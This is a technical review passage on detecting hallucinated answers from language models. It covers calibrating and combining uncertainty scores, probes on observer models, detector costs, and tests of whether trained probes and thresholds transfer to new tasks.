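To calibrate a score, the operator uses labelled answers to fit a curve that converts each score into the share of answers with similar scores that were right. If 60% of the labelled answers with scores near 0.735 were right, a score of 0.735 becomes 0.60. A curve that always rises doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so the AUROC stays the same. Logistic regression combines and calibrates the scores in one step. It uses the same formula as a probe, with the scores in place of the hidden state. With a constant of −4 and weights of 3, 1 and 2, the three scores above give a calibrated score of 0.59.

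One calibration curve may not suit every answer. A score of 0.8 might mean a 90% chance of being right for a short answer and 60% for a long one. In 2024, Simon Valentin and colleagues therefore calibrated scores according to attributes of the question and answer. They also found that no single score was best in every case, and that combining scores that need little computation could match or beat detectors that need more. An operator should therefore try combining the scores that need almost no extra computation before generating repeated samples.

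Chauhan and colleagues tested combinations of scores on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks were short questions, code and long answers split into claims. The best combination beat the best individual score in 30 of 32 cases. On short questions, the average gain in AUROC was about 0.03. This comparison uses the best of four ways of combining scores and the best of a longer list of individual scores, both chosen after the results were known.

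Logistic regression often achieved most of the benefit with only 100 to 200 labelled answers. The best combinations were also well calibrated, with an average gap between score and accuracy of at most 0.06. Chauhan and colleagues did not test whether a combination tuned on GPT-4o's answers works on Gemini's, so switching models requires newly labelled answers.

They also trained combinations with restricted access to the model. The table shows AUROC on Big-Math (mathematics problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The probability-only version uses a single answer, and the text-only version uses ten sampled answers.

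| Model | Big-Math, probabilities | Big-Math, text | Big-Math, all scores | SimpleQA, probabilities | SimpleQA, text | SimpleQA, all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

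With the two GPT models, probabilities from one answer did as well as ten samples on SimpleQA and better on Big-Math. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they were almost useless on SimpleQA. One possible reason, which Chauhan and colleagues don't test, is that the Gemini 2.5 models can reason before they answer. Such a model may settle on an answer while reasoning and then give it a high probability whether or not it is right.

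They describe text-only combinations as nearly as effective as full ones. That holds for SimpleQA, where the average gap is 0.01, but the gap is 0.05 on the two mathematics datasets. Small differences in these results call for caution. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, the best text-only score has an AUROC of 0.828, while the best score overall has a lower one, 0.818. This could not happen if both came from the same scores and test answers.

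### Probing an open model that reads the answer

An operator can't read a closed model's hidden states, but can give its answer to an open-weight model and read those instead. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, call the second model an observer. It reads a set of source passages, the question and the finished answer, and writes nothing. The method then takes four steps:

1. Take the observer's hidden states at a middle layer for every token of the answer, and average them.
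2. Rescale each entry of the average so that all of them vary by a similar amount.
3. Reduce the result to 512 numbers along the directions in which the training answers vary most.
4. Apply a logistic regression trained on labelled answers.

The third step limits how much the probe can memorise. Without this step and with default settings, the probe separated its training answers almost perfectly but scored only 0.79 to 0.85 on new ones. Penalising large weights more strongly reduced this overfitting as well as the third step did.

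Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probe on 15,090 RAGTruth answers and tested it on 2,700 others. Its AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.89 across four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When they asked the same observers directly whether an answer contained anything unsupported, AUROC was 0.42 to 0.73. They used a single untuned prompt for this, so a better one would probably narrow the gap.

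The table breaks down the results for the 14-billion-parameter observer by the model that wrote the answers. The last column averages the probe's score with the score from LettuceDetect, a text classifier trained on the same dataset to mark unsupported passages.

| Model that wrote the answers | Answers with a hallucination | Probe | Probe with LettuceDetect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9% | 0.81 | 0.87 (0.81–0.93) |
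| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10% | 0.82 | 0.86 (0.79–0.92) |
| Llama-2-70B | 38% | 0.87 | 0.90 (0.87–0.93) |
| Llama-2-13B | 46% | 0.92 | 0.93 (0.91–0.96) |
| Llama-2-7B | 50% | 0.84 | 0.88 (0.84–0.91) |
| Mistral-7B | 56% | 0.89 | 0.93 (0.91–0.95) |

The method works on closed models, though the GPT-4 result is based on only 42 hallucinated answers. The overall figure of 0.89 is slightly inflated, because a probe scores higher by detecting which models and tasks have high error rates. The six separate results average 0.86.

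The probe's training data won't usually include answers from an operator's own model. To simulate this, Rathmayr and colleagues retrained the probe several times, each time leaving out one model's answers and testing on that model. They report that performance fell by no more than about 0.02. The threshold transfers less well. At a cut-off of 0.5, the probe's F1 was 0.76 over all answers but 0.40 on those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which make errors less often.

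Hussain and Kantarcioglu found nearly every detector close to chance on RAGTruth, but Rathmayr and colleagues' probe worked with the same expert labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's model was reading answers that other models had written, which may have hurt detection, but Rathmayr and colleagues' observers were also reading other models' answers. Averaging over the whole answer and training on far more data are likelier reasons for the probe's better results.

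Nearly all the evidence comes from this one benchmark, whose answers date from 2023. The training and test labels follow the same annotation rules, so the probe may have learned those rules rather than a general way to tell what a source supports. On HaluEval, AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for questions but only 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries.

RAGTruth also tests whether supplied passages support an answer. For trivia without passages, the observer must rely on what it learned in training. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) tests this case on TriviaQA. It inserts a few extra vectors into the model's input as if they were tokens and trains them together with a linear probe, leaving the model unchanged. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and five extra vectors, training adjusts about 25,000 numbers. When Qwen3-32B scored its own TriviaQA answers,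 the extra vectors raised the probe's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.87.

Mrykhin and Malykh then trained a detector on each model's own answers and had it score the other models' answers. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and added Gemma 3 12B to test transfer between families. Detectors still worked on other models' answers, both within the Qwen3 family and between families. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, but the best detector for a given set of answers was usually the largest, Qwen3-32B. Small detectors tended to do worse on answers from stronger models.

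A likely reason is that larger models know more facts. If so, the method will work worst on leading closed models, where operators most want it, because these models probably know more than any open model an operator can run. This is a guess, since Mrykhin and Malykh tested no closed model. They also trained each detector only on its own model's answers, which may explain why detectors did best on those answers. An operator could avoid this problem by labelling some of the closed model's answers and training the observer's probe on them.

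### Access, ability and the errors that remain

When a detector scores lower on a closed model than on an open one, lack of access to the model's internals is only one possible cause. The closed model may also be better or worse at evaluating its own answers, or its errors may be harder to detect.

Grounding Probes gave its probe the same access to all six models, so differences in access can't explain why the probe scored lower on the two closed ones. Those models made far fewer errors, and the remaining errors may have been subtler.

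Self-consistent errors can produce the same effect. Suppose semantic entropy has the AUROCs that Tan and colleagues measured, 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. If 20% of one model's errors were self-consistent and 60% of another's were, the same detector with the same access would score 0.80 on the first model and 0.63 on the second.

To measure the effect of access alone, an evaluator should keep the answers fixed and vary only the information available to the detectors. With an open model, this means scoring the same answers with hidden states, then with probabilities, then with text only. Chauhan and colleagues' table compares two of these levels, and the value of probabilities differs between GPT-4o and Gemini.

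A model's ability matters most for detectors that ask the model about its own answers. In the TruthTorchLM comparison, GPT-4o-mini's P(True) score on GSM8K was 0.18 higher than Llama-3-8B's, although P(True) had the access it needed to both models. Having both models grade the same answers would show which grades better. To compare how hard their errors are to detect, the evaluator can choose questions that each model gets right about half the time, then count how many of each model's errors recur in every sample.

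### What it costs to score 1,000 answers

This example uses the prices on OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page, which are $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. If each prompt has 100 tokens, each answer has 50, and reasoning is off, generating 1,000 answers costs $0.88. The table shows how much each detector adds to that cost.

| Detector | Extra input tokens | Extra output tokens | Extra cost |
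|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities from the original answers | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| GPT-5.2 as judge, number only | 250,000 | 5,000 | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 as judge, 500 tokens of reasoning first | 250,000 | 505,000 | $7.51 |
| Ten samples, clustered by a small local model | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | $8.75, plus the machine |
| Ten samples, clustered by GPT-5.2 | 4.6 to 19 million | 590,000 to 950,000 | $16 to $47 |

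The judge rows are based on 250 input tokens for the instructions, question and answer, and five output tokens for the rating. The last row is based on 200 input tokens and five output tokens for each entailment check. Ten samples with the same meaning need 18 checks, and ten with all different meanings need 90, so clustering can cost more than generating the samples.

A small entailment model avoids most of that expense. Bouchard and Chauhan's full experiment took between half an hour and three hours per 1,000 questions on a machine with one modest graphics processor. At an assumed $1 an hour, the machine would add at most $3. An observer probe costs even less. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes took 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer, so 1,000 answers take between one and just over three minutes on a data-centre processor, or about $0.03 to $0.11 at $2 an hour.

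Reasoning makes sampling more expensive. If the model generates 1,000 reasoning tokens before each answer and the provider bills them as output, ten samples for each of the 1,000 questions cost about $149, while the number-only judge still costs $0.51. Labelling can also cost more than the computation. At two minutes per answer, labelling the 200 answers needed to tune a combination takes almost seven hours.

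## Testing whether a detector works on a new task

Saying that a detector transfers to a new task can mean three things: an untrained method ranks answers well on both tasks, a trained detector works on a task it wasn't trained on, or a threshold means the same thing on both tasks. A detector can succeed at one of these and fail at another, so each needs its own test.

### How to test each kind of transfer

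For an untrained method such as semantic entropy, the evaluator fixes the settings on task A, including the prompt, the number of samples and the entailment model, then measures AUROC on both A and B. A lower score on B may only mean that B is harder. In the TruthTorchLM comparison, for example, nearly every detector scored lower on biographies than on trivia. Running several methods on both tasks shows whether one method's score drops more than the others.

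A test of a trained detector needs three scores on task B. Suppose a probe trained on trivia is tested on arithmetic, with these invented results:

| Detector | AUROC on arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on arithmetic | 0.90 |
| Probe trained on trivia | 0.70 |
| Token probabilities, no training | 0.75 |

The trivia probe does much better than guessing, so some of what it learned carries over to arithmetic. But it scores 0.20 lower than a probe trained on arithmetic, and an operator without arithmetic labels would do better with token probabilities. Every choice behind the transferred probe, including its layer and token, must be made using only data from task A, because otherwise the probe already contains information about B.

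To test whether a threshold transfers from task A to task B, the evaluator sets it on A to catch, say, 80% of wrong answers, then applies it unchanged to B and measures the share it catches. Bakman and colleagues ran this test between GSM8K and TriviaQA, and the threshold for P(True) missed its target by 25.5 percentage points on average. If a new threshold is needed, 100 wrong answers from B are enough to estimate the share caught to within about 8 percentage points.

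Even if a threshold catches the same share of errors on two tasks, its flags can be less reliable on one of them. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones on both A and B. If 40% of the answers on A are wrong, 73% of the answers it flags there are wrong. If 10% of the answers on B are wrong, only 31% of the answers it flags there are wrong.

### A test across ten datasets

Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others, using two versions each of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The table lists the datasets, with AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The baseline, which needs no training, is the lowest logit among the tokens of the exact answer. The last column gives the AUROC of a probe trained on the same dataset, which is a rough upper limit for a transferred probe.

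| Dataset | What the model has to do | Baseline | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | recall a fact | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Movies | name the actor who played a role | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| HotpotQA | combine several facts | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| HotpotQA with documents | find and combine facts in a text | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Natural Questions with documents | find a fact in a text | 0.69 | 0.86 |
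| Winobias | decide which person a pronoun refers to | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Winogrande | decide what a pronoun refers to | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| MNLI | decide whether one sentence follows from another | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Math | solve a word problem | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | decide whether a film review is positive | 0.87 | 0.97 |

Most transferred probes scored above 0.5 but rarely did better than the baseline, so their scores are weak evidence of a general signal of truth. The exceptions were mostly probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, which test factual recall, and among Winobias, Winogrande and MNLI, which test common-sense reasoning. Transfer between TriviaQA and Math was asymmetric, which Orgad and colleagues could not explain. They conclude that models represent truth in several ways, depending on the skill a task needs.

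A probe's gain over the baseline depends on how good the baseline is. On the three recall datasets, even a probe trained on the same dataset it is tested on beats the baseline by only 0.07 to 0.10, so a transferred probe has little room to improve on it. On the common-sense datasets, the baseline is close to guessing, so almost any transfer counts as a gain. A fairer comparison would also include how much of the same-dataset score each transferred probe keeps.

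Orgad and colleagues made two design choices that raise the transfer scores. They picked the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset, which an operator without labels for the new task could not do. They also scored each transfer by the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC.

This second choice counts a reversed signal as a success. A probe with an AUROC of 0.30 on a new task usually gives wrong answers higher truth scores than right ones, but the formula changes its result to 0.70. As in OpenHalDet, no result can then fall below 0.5, so a score above 0.5 is not by itself evidence of transfer. The formula is useful for testing whether a direction in the hidden states carries any information about errors, but an operator who used this probe would tend to accept wrong answers and reject right ones. About 40 labelled answers from the new task, half of them wrong, would usually be enough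 to detect a reversal this strong.

Because both choices help the transferred probes, their failure to beat token probabilities is more convincing.

### When a detector recognises the task instead of the error

A test set that pools several tasks can make a detector look more general than it is. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) shows this with RAGTruth, in which models answer questions, summarise articles and turn structured data into text. The paper's simplest detector flags every response to a data-to-text prompt and nothing else.

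For Llama-2-7B, the published scores imply a test set of 150 answers per task, with these results for the rule:

| Task | Hallucinated answers | Sound answers | Flagged by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to text | 123 | 27 | all |
| Question answering | 52 | 98 | none |
| Summaries | 51 | 99 | none |

The rule flags 123 of 226 hallucinated answers (54%) and passes 197 of 224 sound ones (88%). For a detector with two possible scores, AUROC is the average of these two percentages, or 0.71. The rule gives every answer within a task the same score, so its AUROC on any single task is 0.5.

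ReDeEP, a white-box detector that combines attention scores with changes in hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.73 when the tasks were pooled, but only 0.64 for question answering, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for data to text. Most of its pooled score could therefore come from the difference in error rates between tasks. A probe can easily pick up that difference because the data-to-text prompts contain JSON data. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognise those prompts from Llama's hidden states, and it made no mistakes.

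They then took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and ran them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Detector | RAGTruth, pooled | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Random forest on hidden states | 0.70 | 0.50 |

All four fell close to chance. Training only on RAGTruth's question-answering task did not help the logistic regression, which again scored 0.51 on SQuAD.

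These results may understate what probes can do, because the layers and settings were chosen for their performance on pooled RAGTruth. This favours layers that identify the task well, which doesn't help on SQuAD. A layer chosen for its scores within each task might transfer better. The probes also had little signal to transfer, since a logistic regression using the layer chosen on the pooled data scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even when trained and tested on the same RAGTruth task.

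Methods that don't train on labels can have a similar problem if someone has tuned their settings. With Llama-3-8B, ReDeEP scored 0.62 on the Dolly dataset when its settings were tuned on Dolly and 0.50 when they were tuned on RAGTruth. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore recommend tuning such methods on one dataset and testing them on another, as with trained detectors. They also recommend comparing every detector with simple rules based on features of the training data.

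### Two answers about hallucination neurons

A neuron here is a single unit in the feed-forward network at each layer of a model. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity predicts hallucination. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output on the answer tokens, then trained a logistic regression on these measurements with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand had a nonzero weight.

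The detector was trained on TriviaQA and tested on three other sets: NQ-Open, BioASQ, and questions about things that don't exist, such as "Who manufactures the medicine volor pri octacap?" The table shows accuracy averaged over six models, along with a control that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Test set | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 79% | 62% |
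| NQ-Open | 69% | 57% |
| BioASQ | 71% | 58% |
| Invented things | 81% | 62% |

The selected neurons are clearly still informative on new question sets. But Gao and colleagues give no results for classifiers trained on those sets or for token probabilities, so the table can't show how much accuracy was lost in the transfer or whether the neurons are worth using instead of token probabilities. On questions about invented things, any confident answer is a hallucination, so the classifier may only need to tell answers from refusals. The average also hides a failure with Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy was 43%, compared with 51% for random neurons.

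Two studies tested the idea further, with apparently opposite results. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) trained a classifier in each of six domains and tested it in all six. Averaged over five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers for Gemma 3 4B on three question sets, and each classifier worked better than chance on the other two sets. Average AUROC was 0.83 on the same set and 0.73 on a new one.

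The studies differ most in what they count as a new domain:

| | Cavus and colleagues | Vaddi and Vaddi |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | trivia, biomedicine, web searches | trivia, law, finance, science, ethics, computer code |
| Kind of answer | free text | free text for trivia, otherwise mostly a choice from fixed options |
| What counts as an error | a wrong fact | any wrong choice, such as calling a neutral sentence about a company positive |
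| Questions kept | those with ten right or ten wrong answers in ten samples | 1,000 per domain, without that filter |

All three sets that Cavus and colleagues used consist of factual questions, so their result fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that detectors transfer among recall tasks. Cavus and colleagues also filtered out questions that a model gets right only some of the time, which are probably the hardest to classify.

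Vaddi and Vaddi varied the subject, the skill and the answer format all at once. Even their classifier trained on trivia scored only 0.51 to 0.63 in the other domains. The best transfer was between legal and science questions, at 0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both need structured reasoning, but both datasets are also multiple choice, which could also explain the transfer. The computer code task was a poor test of transfer, since classifiers trained on it reached only 0.585 on code. Leaving it out changes little, though, as the other five domains average 0.82 within a domain and 0.59 across domains.

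Some of their classifiers gave strongly reversed scores on a new task. With Nemotron-4B, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions. The formula that Orgad and colleagues used would turn that into 0.79 and raise the five-model average for that pair of tasks from 0.51 to at least 0.62. An average close to 0.5 can therefore hide a classifier that fails badly on one model.

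Vaddi and Vaddi take the reversals as a sign that the neurons that predict errors in one domain predict right answers in another. Fixed answer options could be a simpler explanation. If a model chooses the first option too often, it will be wrong more often when it does, and a classifier can learn to treat that choice as a sign of error. If the first option is usually right on the next task, the classifier's scores will be reversed. Computing AUROC separately for each option the model chose would test this. Some test sets have as few as 26 answers, so individual extreme scores may also be partly due to chance.

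The two studies are therefore compatible. A classifier trained on factual questions can work on other factual questions but may fail when the model has to do a different kind of task. Asking the same science questions in both free-text and multiple-choice form would show how much of the drop in performance comes from the format.

Cavus and colleagues' results also distinguish how well a classifier ranks outputs from how well its threshold separates right outputs from wrong ones. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, depends on that threshold.

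| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | BioASQ | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| TriviaQA | NQ-Open | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| BioASQ | BioASQ | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| BioASQ | TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| BioASQ | NQ-Open | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| NQ-Open | NQ-Open | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| NQ-Open | TriviaQA | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| NQ-Open | BioASQ | 0.81 | 0.54 |

The classifier trained on NQ-Open ranks BioASQ answers well, but its threshold is almost useless there, probably because nearly all the scores fall on one side of it. Setting a new threshold with labelled BioASQ answers would fix this without retraining the classifier.

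The BioASQ classifier does best on its own data and worst elsewhere, which suggests that it relies on a shortcut. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, point out that BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, unlike their other datasets. If a model usually gets those right and the others wrong, a classifier can score well by recognising which questions are yes-or-no. This would help very little on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, where such questions are rare. Cavus and colleagues could check for this shortcut by testing the classifier on BioASQ without the yes-or-no questions.

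### Predicting semantic entropy instead of correctness

Several proposals try to stop detectors from learning features that are specific to the training task. Kossen and colleagues change what the probe learns to predict. Their semantic entropy probe works as follows:

1. Ask the model a training question, keep its most probable answer, and save one hidden state.
2. Draw ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and compute their semantic entropy.
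3. Label the question "high" or "low", with a cut-off that makes the entropies within each group as similar as possible.
4. Train a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state.

The probe needs no correctness labels and, once trained, only one answer per question. The hope is that a model's hidden states represent its uncertainty similarly on every task. A probe trained on correctness may instead learn which subjects the model is bad at.

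Kossen and colleagues compared probes trained to predict semantic entropy with probes trained to predict correctness, using TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ-Open. The two kinds performed about equally when training and test questions came from the same dataset. On unseen datasets, the semantic entropy probes had a higher AUROC, by 7.7 to 10.5 points for short answers and by 2.2 and 6.2 points for full sentences. They still did worse than computing semantic entropy directly from ten sampled answers. The classifier trained by Farquhar and colleagues also did worse on unseen datasets, so the problem is not limited to one kind of probe.

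A separate experiment shows that the probe responds to more than the type of question. Kossen and colleagues trained it on TriviaQA questions without supporting text, then added a passage containing the answer to each prompt. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data included no prompts with passages.

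The experiments did not test transfer to arithmetic, because all four datasets consist of factual questions. Worked solutions are also hard to cluster by meaning, so the semantic entropy used to train the probe could itself be misleading for arithmetic. Semantic entropy also misses errors that the model repeats consistently, so a probe that worked on a new task would still miss them.

### Prompting the model to consider truth

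PRISM, from *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), puts each statement into a question such as "Does the statement '[statement]' accurately reflect the truth?" and trains the probe on the model's hidden state at the end of the question. The question is meant to make the hidden state represent the statement's truth more and its topic less.

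They checked this on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements about six topics. For each topic, they computed a truth direction:

truth direction = average hidden state of true statements − average hidden state of false statements

If two topics have the same direction, a probe trained on one should work on the other. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average similarity over the 15 pairs of topics rose from 0.46 to 0.79 when the prompt included the question "Is the above statement correct?"

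Zhang and colleagues report that PRISM improves the transfer of existing probes. But their test is easier than transferring a probe from trivia to arithmetic, because the task is always to judge a short, ready-made statement, and only the topic and sometimes the grammar change. They also used labels from all six topics to choose the final question from ten candidates. A strict test would use only labels from the training topic, although with so few candidates, the advantage from using the other labels is probably small.

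Li and colleagues include PRISM in OpenHalDet, but they train it on labelled answers from each dataset they test it on, so we can't tell from its scores there whether it transfers to a new task.

### Looking for sudden changes in a conversation

SpikeScore uses a trained probe but ignores whether its scores are high or low. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, continue the conversation after the model's first answer with prepared follow-up prompts, until the model has given 20 answers. SAPLMA scores each one. Deng and colleagues expect a model that began with a hallucination to contradict itself more, which should make the scores jump. With S(k) for the score of answer k:

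SpikeScore = the largest value of |S(k + 1) − 2S(k) + S(k − 1)|

If three successive scores are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, the value is |0.7 − 0.6 + 0.8| = 0.9. If they are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, the value is 0.2. Deng and colleagues treat a high SpikeScore as a sign that the first answer was a hallucination, regardless of the score SAPLMA gave that answer.

The formula removes two ways a probe can fail on a new task. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the SpikeScore, because the additions cancel. Reversing the scores doesn't change it either, since 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3 also give 0.9, so a probe with a backwards signal can still produce a useful SpikeScore. However, if the scores all move closer together on the new task, the spikes shrink and a threshold set on the old task will catch fewer errors.

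Deng and colleagues used six datasets, including TriviaQA, SVAMP and Math, a set of competition problems. They trained the probe on one and tested it on the other five. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average SpikeScore of hallucinated answers was more than twice that of correct ones, whichever dataset they trained on. They also report that SpikeScore transferred better than PRISM and other detectors in tests on four models.

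Those averages come from an equal mixture of the five test datasets, so they may have the same problem that Dubanowska and colleagues found with RAGTruth. If the model makes more errors on competition problems, and conversations about mathematics produce larger spikes whether or not the first answer was right, wrong answers in the mixture will score higher on average even if SpikeScore can't find errors within any one dataset. Separate AUROCs for each pair of training and test datasets would show whether this happened. The method also requires 19 extra answers, each written after a longer conversation than the last, so it needs more computation than semantic entropy with ten samples.

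### Training on several tasks

Orgad and colleagues suggest training on diverse datasets. In principle this should help, because a feature that predicts errors on only one task is less useful when the training data contains several. *Truth is Universal* provides small-scale evidence for this. Training a probe on statements with and without negation stopped it from relying on a direction that reverses between the two.

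Training on more tasks is not enough by itself to make a probe work on a new one. Dubanowska and colleagues' probes trained on all three RAGTruth tasks still scored close to chance on SQuAD. The mixture may even have led the probes to rely on recognising the task, because the task helped to predict the label. An evaluator can remove this correlation by including equal numbers of right and wrong answers from every task. The probe then has to use differences between right and wrong answers within each task.

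Kossen and colleagues' experiment could add evidence, but the paper describes it inconsistently. According to the main text, each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other three, but according to a figure caption, each was trained on three and tested on the fourth. If the caption is right, correctness probes trained on three sets of factual questions still performed worse than semantic entropy probes on a fourth set.

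A direct test would be to train one probe on trivia alone and another on the same total number of answers from trivia, common-sense questions and documents, then use both to score arithmetic answers. If the totals differed, the second probe might do better only because it had more data.

### From entities in long answers to mathematics

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso and colleagues train probes to score individual tokens in long factual answers, using labels that mark invented names, dates and other entities. They report that these probes also detect wrong answers to mathematics problems, even though the labels covered only entities.

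This is a larger change of task than moving from trivia to biomedicine, and it conflicts with the idea that probes transfer only between similar skills. A probe trained on individual tokens may detect a general sign of uncertainty about the word the model is writing, which could be useful for both a birth date and a final number. Token probabilities may also reflect that uncertainty, so the right test is again the one Orgad and colleagues applied, which checks whether the probe beats the lowest logit of the exact answer and how close it comes to a probe trained on mathematics.

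### The transfers that nobody has measured

For trained detectors, the evidence on this report's three tasks is uneven.

| Trained on | Tested on | What the studies measured |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | other factual questions | several studies, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.87 in the one by Cavus and colleagues |
| Factual questions | arithmetic | TriviaQA to Math by Orgad and colleagues; part of a mixture in the study by Deng and colleagues |
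| Arithmetic | factual questions | the same two studies |
| Long factual answers | mathematics | the entity probes of Obeso and colleagues |
| Factual questions | claims in biographies | no clear test |
| Arithmetic | claims in biographies | no test |

The TruthTorchLM comparison comes closest to a test on biographies, but Yaldiz and colleagues don't report what data they trained LARS and SAPLMA on. It is also the only study that compares untrained methods on all three tasks. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six methods across three domains, none of them arithmetic or biographies, and found that checking answers with an entailment model transferred best. Bakman and colleagues studied thresholds on trivia and arithmetic, but none of these studies took a threshold chosen on another task and applied it to biographies.

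A trivia probe tested on biographies has to read something comparable in both tasks. The last token usually belongs to the answer in a short response, but it has little to do with most of the claims in a biography. Reading the exact answer tokens solves this problem. For example, the probe would read "South Orange" to score the claim about Andrew Shue's birthplace in his biography.

The evaluator would train one probe on TriviaQA and another on claims from biographies, with no person appearing in both the training and test data. Both probes would score the same new claims, alongside the lowest token probability and verbalised confidence, which did best on biographies in the TruthTorchLM comparison. The evaluator should also compute AUROC within each biography, because a probe that only recognises obscure people could do well across all the claims without helping a reader find the false ones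 in a single biography.
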